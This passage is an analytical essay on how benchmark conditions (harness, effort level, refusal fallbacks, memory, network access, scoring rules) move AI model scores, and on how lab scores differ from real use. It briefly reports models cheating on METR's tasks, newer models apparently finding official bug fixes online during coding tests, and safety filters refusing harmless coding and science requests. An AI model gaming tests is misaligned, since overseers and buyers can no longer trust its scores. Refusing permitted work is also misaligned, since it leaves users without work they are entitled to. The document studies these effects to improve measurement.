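A floor by wording would cover users who phrase a request badly or put its parts in an unusual order. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, show how much wording can matter for small models. They asked models to say whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. With the instruction next to the sentence, Phi-4-mini was right 92% of the time and Mistral-7B 88%. When the instruction was moved away, Phi-4-mini dropped to 86% and Mistral-7B to 43%. A buyer who saw only the first figures might have thought the two models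 nearly equal. The same change had little effect on two reasoning benchmarks, so a floor by wording from one kind of task is a poor guide to the floor on another.

Testers should calculate the floor across wordings for each question rather than for the total score. The gains and losses from rewording largely cancel out in a total score, so its floor would look close to the average. Testers would need at least 20 wordings per question to estimate a 5th percentile directly, about twice as many as Faghih and colleagues typically had.

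A per-user floor is the closest match to the cell-edge figure in IMT-Advanced. A developer would measure many users' success rates on their own tasks, then report the rate that 95% of those users reach or exceed. This would show whether a product works well for programmers but badly for, say, people who write to it in Welsh. Only the developer or a large customer is likely to have the records needed, and someone would have to judge whether each task succeeded.

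Small samples also distort this measure. Suppose every user has a true success rate of 80%, and the developer looks at five tasks from each. About 6% of users will have two or fewer successes, so the 5th percentile will be 40%, even though no user is worse off than any other. With 100 tasks per user, it would be about 73%. A developer would have to collect many tasks from each person, or correct the figure statistically, before readers could learn anything from the floor about groups of users who fare worse.

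The ITU simulated 570 users, so it didn't need real ones. An AI tester could similarly invent a few hundred users, each with a job, a language, a way of writing and a folder of files. The floor figure would depend heavily on which users the tester invented, as the ITU's depended on putting everyone in its urban test in a vehicle. But testers could use the same invented users for every developer, and outsiders could inspect the list.

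Until someone builds such a test, the most practical floor is probably the share of tasks that a model solves in at least nine of ten attempts, at default settings and with ten different wordings. Model A would score 80%. Model B would score about 38%, because it would solve some tasks nine or more times by luck. Its true R(0.9) is zero, so this estimate is rough, but it separates two models that have the same single-attempt score.

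### Cost, rare failures and the press

Ten attempts cost ten times as much as one, and at the prices of some current benchmarks, that expense would exclude universities and small companies. SPEC estimates that a full base and peak run of one of its suites can take 18 hours on a 2019 machine. Its example is not much help here, though, because the SPEC tester already owns the machine, whereas an AI tester usually pays for every run.

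Repeating only some of the tasks would reduce the number of attempts needed. A tester with a 500-task benchmark could run everything once, then pick 50 tasks at random and run each of them nine more times, for a total of 950 attempts, or 1.9 times as many as a single run. The floor would be much less precise than the average, with a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish Model A from Model B, but not to rank two models whose floors differ by 5 points. The same ten attempts on each repeated task would be enough to calculate the average, pass@10, pass^10 and the share of tasks solved at least nine times.

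Repeated runs are much less useful for detecting rare failures. A model that passes a task ten times out of ten may still have a true success rate as low as 74%, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 5%. If an agent deletes the wrong folder once in 1,000 tasks, an office that gives it 1,000 tasks a day would expect about one such failure a day, but ten attempts have only a 1% chance of showing it. To be 95% confident that the failure happens less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts with no failures.

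A floor based on ten attempts should therefore not reassure anyone about rare disasters. Testers can look for them more effectively by building situations that make the mistake likely, such as two folders with nearly the same name, and counting how often the agent makes it. Such a test can reveal a danger in far fewer attempts, though it doesn't measure how often the situation arises in ordinary work.

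Publishing more figures also doesn't mean that anyone will quote them, as SPEC's history suggests. SPEC introduced its first baseline rules for the 1992 version of the benchmark, to limit "esoteric compiler technology". Tech Monitor reported at the time that manufacturers would soon have to show a base result beside every peak result. SPEC then weakened the plan, so that manufacturers only had to make base results available. A later Tech Monitor article reported that the newsletter *Benchpress* had looked for base results in manufacturers' press releases and product materials from July to the end of 1994 and found none.

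SPEC made the base result mandatory in every report on the next version, CPU95. According to *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks*, SPEC also limited base to four compiler options and replaced the best run with the median. The earlier voluntary rule failed, which is good evidence that AI developers won't put a lower figure in their announcements just because it appears in a technical document.

SPEC's current rules still allow selective quotation. A company that publishes a peak result anywhere other than SPEC's website has to supply the base result only if someone asks. SPEC also lets companies publish an estimated peak figure without an estimated base figure. A journalist who writes from the press release may never see the lower base figure.

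An AI rule would work better if it applied to the announcement itself. Developers would have to print typical and floor figures beside each headline score, in the same sentence or table row and at the same size. They wouldn't need to do this for every result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement has 40 rows of results, and tripling the figures in all of them would make the table hard to read. But its opening paragraph includes only three benchmarks, the ones most reports repeat. Some journalists would still quote only the largest figure, but their readers and the developer's rivals could find the other two beside it in the announcement.

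## How far the test conditions move a score

Rules for announcing scores are worthwhile only if test conditions change scores enough to mislead a buyer. A gap of a point or two between peak and typical performance would hardly matter. Testers have measured many of the conditions one at a time, with results ranging from no detectable effect to about 80 percentage points.

### The harness: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

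One of the largest recorded effects dates from the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize ran the model on its semi-private games with two harnesses at six effort levels, and published a score and a cost for each.

| Effort level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
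| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 points |

The two scores that most reports compare, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 points. TNW pointed out that the model scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

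The main cause is probably memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In these games a model receives a grid, reasons about it, makes a move and receives the new grid. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost its early moves.

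OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Like the Provider Adapter, these settings preserve the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Keeping a model's earlier reasoning also saves money. Without it, the model must work out the game again before each move, and the customer pays for the repeated reasoning. OpenAI found that with the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned less before each move and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's runs were about 3.66 times faster with the Provider Adapter.

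The costs in the table mostly fall as the effort level rises, the reverse of the usual pattern. With the Standard harness, a run with no reasoning cost nearly twice as much as one at maximum effort. ARC Prize does not explain this, but a likely reason is that a model that doesn't understand a game keeps making moves, and each move is another paid request. ARC Prize also does not explain why low effort scored only half as much as no reasoning. It makes only one run at each setting, so some of the differences between neighbouring rows may be luck, but luck is very unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points or more at all six levels.

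OpenAI and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from such results. In July, OpenAI recommended that people comparing models rely on tests that use the same settings as its own products. ARC Prize still considers its Standard harness the consistent way to compare providers, though it now reports both results. It called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in capability but declined to call it AGI. According to The Decoder, François Chollet of ARC Prize had already said that a provider's own settings were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

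The harness can also change the ranking of models. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder reported OpenAI's 38.3% in July as beating Claude Opus 5, but only one of the models had a better harness in that comparison. The comparison probably also mixed two sets of games, since GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games even with the official harness.

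In September, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5 by about 32 points with the Standard harness. But Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% and completed every level with the Strands harness. This is a vendor's result for its own product, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the benchmark can't separate the two models when each has software that suits it, even though it separates them clearly when the software is minimal.

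Other benchmarks show smaller effects. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Those figures are probably a better guide to ordinary coding work than ARC-AGI-3 is, because playing an unfamiliar game depends heavily on remembering what earlier moves revealed. The programming interface used to reach the model can also matter. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and a widely used standard one on tau-bench, a test with a simulated customer.

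The format in which a harness collects answers can have an effect nearly as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) asked models to set up simulations of particle collisions. In one version, the model wrote commands in the simulation program's own language. In the other, it filled in named fields, such as the beam energy and the number of collisions, and ordinary software turned them into commands. Singh and Vempati tried five requests both ways on 42 installations of various models. When the model wrote the commands itself, 21 of 210 attempts passed, compared with 159 of 210 when it filled in the fields.

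The second version also made it clearer which facts the model had to supply, so the format may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a laboratory that saw only the first result would think most of these models useless for the job, even though fairly simple software could make many of them useful.

### The launch figures that OpenAI revised

OpenAI changed several of its benchmark numbers in the hours around the GPT-6 Astra launch. It published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and put it back up later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for Fortune. OpenAI told her it had withdrawn the page for a reason unrelated to the benchmark figures.

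| Figure in the announcement | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks on recent Chrome flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
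| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath throughout, so the drop in Claude Fable 5.1's score temporarily widened GPT-6 Astra's lead from about 10 points to about 20. All the FrontierMath percentages are consistent with a set of 41 problems, so Claude Fable 5.1's drop of nearly 10 points would be a difference of four problems.

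OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. Variation of that size could explain the change on Terminal-Bench, but it is a poor explanation for a hallucination rate that halved and then doubled.

OpenAI also gave two accounts of the Chrome test. It told Forlini that it might restore the 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, which would make 5.5% the fairer figure for a customer. OpenAI did restore the 5.5%, but in a footnote it attributed the lower score to a turn limit that customers would not face, which would make 11.5% the fairer figure.

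Before the launch, OpenAI raised GPT-6 Astra's reported ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists to 99.9% on the published page. These scores match ARC Prize's results for the "max" and "high" effort levels respectively, so OpenAI probably switched to the effort level that scored higher.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that developers can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing. They also noted that OpenAI's technical report on the model doesn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which works on benchmarks, was less suspicious. He said the model version, harness and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch, and suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score. Some of the revisions also helped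 Anthropic's models, and most of the others did not last. A note like the one Chen suggests would let readers distinguish a corrected mistake from a search for a better number.

### The effort level

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, at each of the model's five effort levels. Between the lowest level and the highest, output rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, and the score rose from 58 to 66. That is an average of a little over 2 points for each doubling of tokens. Going from the second-highest level to the highest added 1 point and raised the cost per task by 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76.

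Whichever effort level a product uses by default, the model scores at most 8 points below the headline. That is still enough to change the order of the models. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.1 came first, 3 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 and 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. At its lowest level, it scored below both of those models at maximum effort. A buyer who plans to run it cheaply should compare it with other models at a similar price, which is possible because Artificial Analysis publishes the score at each level.

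OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra shows only the highest score at any effort level, so a customer who stays at the default level can't tell whether the default score is 1 point lower or 20. In ARC Prize's results, GPT-6 Astra's best effort level scored 45 points more than its worst with the Standard harness, but only 3 points more with the Provider Adapter. Any statement of how effort affects a benchmark score therefore has to name the harness too.

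Testers were still ranking models at maximum effort in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares GPT-6.2 Astra with rival models "at their top effort settings". It also prominently reports that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens by reporting better results and fewer output tokens, whereas the September announcement opened with three benchmark scores.

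The tasks can also change between launches. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index in September and 57 in November, because Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index with harder tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 on the new version, 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra. Someone who compared that 62 with the 61 from September would conclude that OpenAI had barely improved the model.

### Refusals

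Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, came with software that screened each request for dangerous topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI development. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps. Companies using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback.

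Vals AI, another independent tester, scored the model both ways. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, it got 93.18% with the fallback, which ranked second, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, which ranked 94th. Claude Opus 4.8 gave about 40% of the correct answers counted in the higher score.

Both scores reflect conditions a customer could encounter. A student using Anthropic's app would get the mixture of models, and a company using the API without the fallback would get the refusals. Neither score measures what Claude Fable 5 itself knows about science, because no one outside Anthropic could see its answers to the flagged questions.

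On the Vals Index, a broader set of tasks that resemble paid work, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Refusals matter a great deal in a few subjects, such as vaccine development, and very little in most others, so a law firm could ignore them.

The next version showed the same pattern. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the Vals Index falls from 67.87% to 66.85% and Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 85.02% to 79.03% when tasks that used a fallback count as failures. On SRE Bench, where 195 of 262 tasks used a fallback, the score falls from 22.90% to 10.69%.

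Benchmarks may also overstate how often ordinary users encounter these refusals. Anthropic said the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions, while Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded it in about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. The two measures are not quite the same, because one session can contain many requests.

A developer can change the screening after launch, which makes old scores obsolete. Mercor, which runs tests of professional work, retested Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic re-released it under the same name with a stricter filter for cybersecurity. The model scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering test, roughly 10 points lower than in June. The filter had flagged harmless requests to write and fix code.

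### Computing resources and network access

Memory limits alone can move a score by several points. Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, under six memory settings, from a strict limit to none. Under the strictest, the system stopped a task as soon as it used more memory than the benchmark recommended. Such faults ended 5.8% of tasks under that limit and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit.

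Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway, and the change in the score was within the noise. Beyond that, crashes fell by only 1.6 more points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. The model could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, so the test had become easier.

The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. Anthropic gave a model up to five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and its score rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points on such tests until they know that the setups matched. OpenAI's launch table put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 2.1 points, which is below that threshold.

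A common rule can largely fix this condition. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, used Anthropic's method to choose limits generous enough not to affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. Claude Sonnet 5, which used more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5, still occasionally ran out of time. OpenAI's 2.1-point lead is therefore less likely to be due to the limits, provided that both models ran under the new ones.

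Access to the internet can matter more than memory. Many coding benchmarks use old bugs from public projects, so the official fix is available online and sometimes in the project's own later history. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, hid that history and blocked most network access, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort scored 9.1 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 scored 7.5 points lower. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point. Newer models are apparently better at finding the fix or more likely to look for it, so a gap in the rules can inflate their scores even if it hardly affected earlier models.

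### The scoring rule

Models can also cheat on a test, and their scores then depend on how the tester counts those attempts. When it counted cheating attempts as failures, METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 11.3 hours. The estimate rises to 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and to more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

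Smaller choices can change results nearly as much. In the particle physics test, the grader for the fields removed any formatting marks around an answer before reading it, but the grader for the program's own language rejected answers that had them. Singh and Vempati regraded the models' existing answers on 17 of the installations, once with formatting allowed by both graders and once with it forbidden by both. With formatting allowed, 72 of 85 answers passed with the fields and 11 of 85 with the program's own language. With it forbidden, 20 and 2 passed. The fields did better under either rule, but the stricter rule cut their pass rate from 85% to 24%.

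### Where conditions made little difference

The best evidence against strict rules comes from GPQA Diamond, a simpler kind of test. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own results for leading models from eight developers, released between 2023 and 2025. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

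Developers reported seven of the eight published scores (for Mistral's model, Epoch AI used another tester's result that the company had endorsed). Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's scores, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data would also fit an average exaggeration of about 3 points. Either way, this result is not evidence that developers routinely inflate their scores on this test by a large amount.

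Test conditions have few ways to affect a GPQA Diamond score, because a model only reads a question and picks one of four answers, without tools or a long record to remember. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be noise. But a year later, Claude Fable 5 received two scores on the same benchmark that were nearly 38 points apart. Epoch AI ran its comparison before developers put such strict filters on their best models, so it can't show that today's published GPQA Diamond scores are equally safe to compare.

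Repeating a test under the same conditions usually changes the result much less than changing the harness does. Singh and Vempati ran ten models five times each on all 28 of their main tasks. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0126. The outcome was the same in all five runs for 82.5% of the model-task pairs.

The number of tasks passed varied more, by up to three between a model's best and worst runs. That is 11 percentage points on a 28-task test, so even this fairly stable benchmark can't rank models that are one or two passes apart.

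Coding agents' scores also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even at a temperature of zero, where chance should play no part, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. An agent takes many steps, and a small difference early on can lead it to a different solution.

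### Effects by condition

Testers are more likely to publish an effect that surprised them, so the typical effect of each condition is probably smaller than the largest effects reported here. The effects also can't be added together, because one condition often changes the effect of another, as the harness did with effort.

Even so, they support rules for agent tests much more strongly than rules for question-and-answer tests. A developer could publish a GPQA Diamond score with little more than a note on refusals. A buyer can learn very little from an ARC-AGI-3 score without knowing the harness.

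| Condition | Test and model | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | 36 to 81 points at the same effort level |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 11% and 15% |
| Answer format | Particle physics software, 42 installations | Pass rate of 10% or 76% |
| Effort level | Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 points |
| Effort level | ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | 45 points with the Standard harness, 3 with the Provider Adapter |
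| Refusals | GPQA Diamond, Claude Fable 5 | 38 points |
| Refusals | Vals Index, Claude Fable 5 | 0.2 points |
| Memory and other resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0, a Claude model | 6 points |
| Memory | SWE-bench, a Claude model | 1.5 points |
| Network access and project history | SWE-bench Multilingual, three models | Less than 1 to 9.1 points |
| Treatment of cheating | METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours |
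| Strictness about formatting | Particle physics software, 17 installations | Pass rate of 24% or 85% with the fields |
| Who runs the test | GPQA Diamond, eight models from 2023 to 2025 | 0.2 to 2.8 points, none significant |
| Choice of run | SWE-bench Verified, three models | 2.2 to 6.0 points |

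## Whether a test score predicts results in use

Even if every developer used the same harness, effort level and scoring rule, users could still get much worse results than developers got in testing. A developer may serve a different system from the one it tested. The user's work may be harder than the benchmark's tasks or have to meet a stricter standard. A person may also get less out of a model than a test program does. Common test conditions therefore help users only if models that score higher still tend to perform better in use.

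### Faults and changes in the service

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three server faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A wrong setting on some of Google's TPU chips corrupted text from three models. A compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

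Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first fault to August 5, about four weeks before the company opened its investigation. Anthropic explained the delay by saying that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Suppose a model normally succeeds on 80% of requests, and a fault cuts that rate to 40% for 2% of requests. The average falls only to 79.2%, a drop too small to distinguish from noise in a single run. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the average falls to 73.6%. If the same faulty servers keep handling the same people's requests, those people get a 40% success rate while everyone else still gets 80%. Setting a minimum success rate for the 5th-percentile user would reveal the fault at 16%, but not at 2%.

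Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained again in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Dates in 2026 | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
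| March 4 to April 7 | Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium | Shorter waits, and slightly worse results in Anthropic's own tests |
| March 26 to April 10 | After an hour's break in a session, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | Forgetful and repetitive work |
| April 16 to April 20 | A new instruction limited most final replies to 100 words | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

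None of these changes affected the API, the direct connection that testers often use. A benchmark run through the API would therefore have given the same result all spring, while people using the product got worse code. The bug in the middle row caused the same kind of memory loss that lowered GPT-6 Astra's score so much with ARC Prize's Standard harness.

The change of default is also good evidence for measuring typical performance at default settings. Anthropic put notices and a selector in the program to show people they could raise the effort level, but most stayed on medium. A high-effort score described the performance most of them got in February but overstated it from March 4.

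Anthropic's staff were slow to reproduce the complaints partly because they had been using a different build of Claude Code. The company has promised that more of them will use the public version. OpenAI went further when it investigated complaints about its own coding agent, and moved all internal use to the setup that outside customers have, according to its *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. This safeguard takes little effort, and testers could copy it by running part of a benchmark through the finished product.

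A customer may not get the model they selected. In an OpenAI forum thread from August 2026, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, people complained that a small model, GPT-5.5 mini, was answering when they had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody verified the complaints independently, but someone who appears to be OpenAI staff replied that account activity could temporarily limit access to some models, even for paying subscribers. If a different model answered those subscribers, the published score of the one they chose would not apply.

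### One model, many providers

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so any hosting company can offer it. This makes it easy for testers to keep the model constant and change only the service.

Artificial Analysis (2026) ran three open models on its own machines, following each developer's instructions, and compared commercial providers' results with these reference scores. It tested tool use, scientific reasoning and the ability to find information in long documents. For GLM-5.2, the worst providers scored at most half the reference score on the science questions, because they cut responses off before the model had finished reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, some providers scored 22% on tool use, compared with a reference score of 37%. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference scores, so commercial hosting doesn't necessarily lower a model's results.

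The weakest services for two of the models produced only about half as much text as the reference. A customer who can't afford a full benchmark could treat such short output as a warning sign.

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reported that providers of gpt-oss-120b got noticeably different results on a mathematics competition in August 2025. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported that results in Epoch AI's own experiments varied most when it changed the provider. A developer's published score for an open model is therefore a poor guide for a customer who hasn't checked the provider.

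Some differences may be deliberate. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models because their answers had a different distribution from the reference model's. This doesn't prove that the flagged services were cheating, since *AgentProv* also finds that a provider's hidden instructions to the model can make an honest service look fraudulent in such tests.

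Partial substitution is harder to catch. A provider could answer one request in ten with a cheaper model and bill for the expensive one. If the expensive model succeeds 80% of the time and the cheaper one 60%, the overall success rate falls by only 2 points. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When one answer in ten came from a substitute model, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. An outsider can check whether the advertised model is answering without access to the provider's machines, though one test leaves a fair amount of doubt.

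### Work that has to satisfy a person

On most coding benchmarks, an attempt succeeds if its code passes a set of automated tests. In a real software project, a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to merge it (add it to the main program). METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures the difference between the two standards.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the open-source projects that SWE-bench Verified draws on. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether each patch came from a person or a model. They accepted only 68% of the human patches,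 which shows how much such judgements vary.

METR's averages imply that the automatic grader passed about 58% of the models' attempts and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%. Strict or inconsistent reviewing explains part of that gap, so METR divides the models' merge rate by 68%, the merge rate for human patches. The adjusted rate is about 33%, still 24 points below the grader's pass rate.

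The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR leaves this uncertainty out of its margin of error. Across that range, the gap would be about 16 to 30 points, which is large either way. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Under this looser standard, the scores again came out at roughly half.

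Some rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke something else, while others worked but were badly written. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR expects better prompting would solve many of the problems. The result is out of date for current models, but it is still a good measure of how much a pass on this benchmark meant in 2025.

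Automatic tests can also reject solutions that work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a project's history check one specific change, often made after a long discussion between contributors, and may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR ran a small check for this on 27 tasks and found only one where maintainers approved a patch that the grader had failed. So the automatic grader for SWE-bench Verified was mostly too lenient.

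AI scores on office and freelance work depend heavily on which tasks a tester picks. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on under 2%. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had published GDPval, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts compared AI work with a professional's. They rated GPT-5's work at least as good about 40% of the time.

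The two tests used different standards, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks called for a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, while many of the freelance projects required three-dimensional models, audio or video. GDPval's score would have been the better guide for a company that wanted reports, and the freelance score for one that wanted animated films. Both results are over a year old and do not show what current agents can do.

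### The person using the model

A benchmark program gives the model a complete question and records the whole answer, but people leave things out, misread replies and ignore good advice. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much this affects results in a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the UK, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

Each participant read medical scenarios that doctors had written, then tried to name the likely condition and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

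| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

In a study by Bean and colleagues, people who used a model did no better than the control group. Some gave the model only part of the scenario, and others received a correct suggestion but didn't use it. Neither a standard medical exam nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures, which is a serious problem for tests that replace real users with simulated ones.

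The three models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher exam score would not show that improvement, because the exam question already contains the details.

The best evidence on skilled users comes from software developers. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of METR's first trial, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

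Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. They used tools from early 2025, when the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems by themselves.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to the time either group took.

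The true saving is probably larger, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit were missing. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

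A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speedups of 5% to 25% for different kinds of tasks and developers. Adjusting for the missing tasks and people gives an overall speedup of about 20%, but the adjustment uses assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high speedups. The evidence suggests that AI went from slowing these developers down to speeding them up within a year, though METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

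### Why not measure only in the field?

Because laboratory scores can go wrong in so many ways, one alternative is to measure results in use. Opensignal measured 4G speeds on real phones instead of in simulated cells, so its results already reflected whatever slowed the phones down. An AI equivalent would count finished work, such as support requests that customers don't reopen, or code that is still in the program a month after an agent wrote it. Tuning a model to improve on such a measure would also make it more useful.

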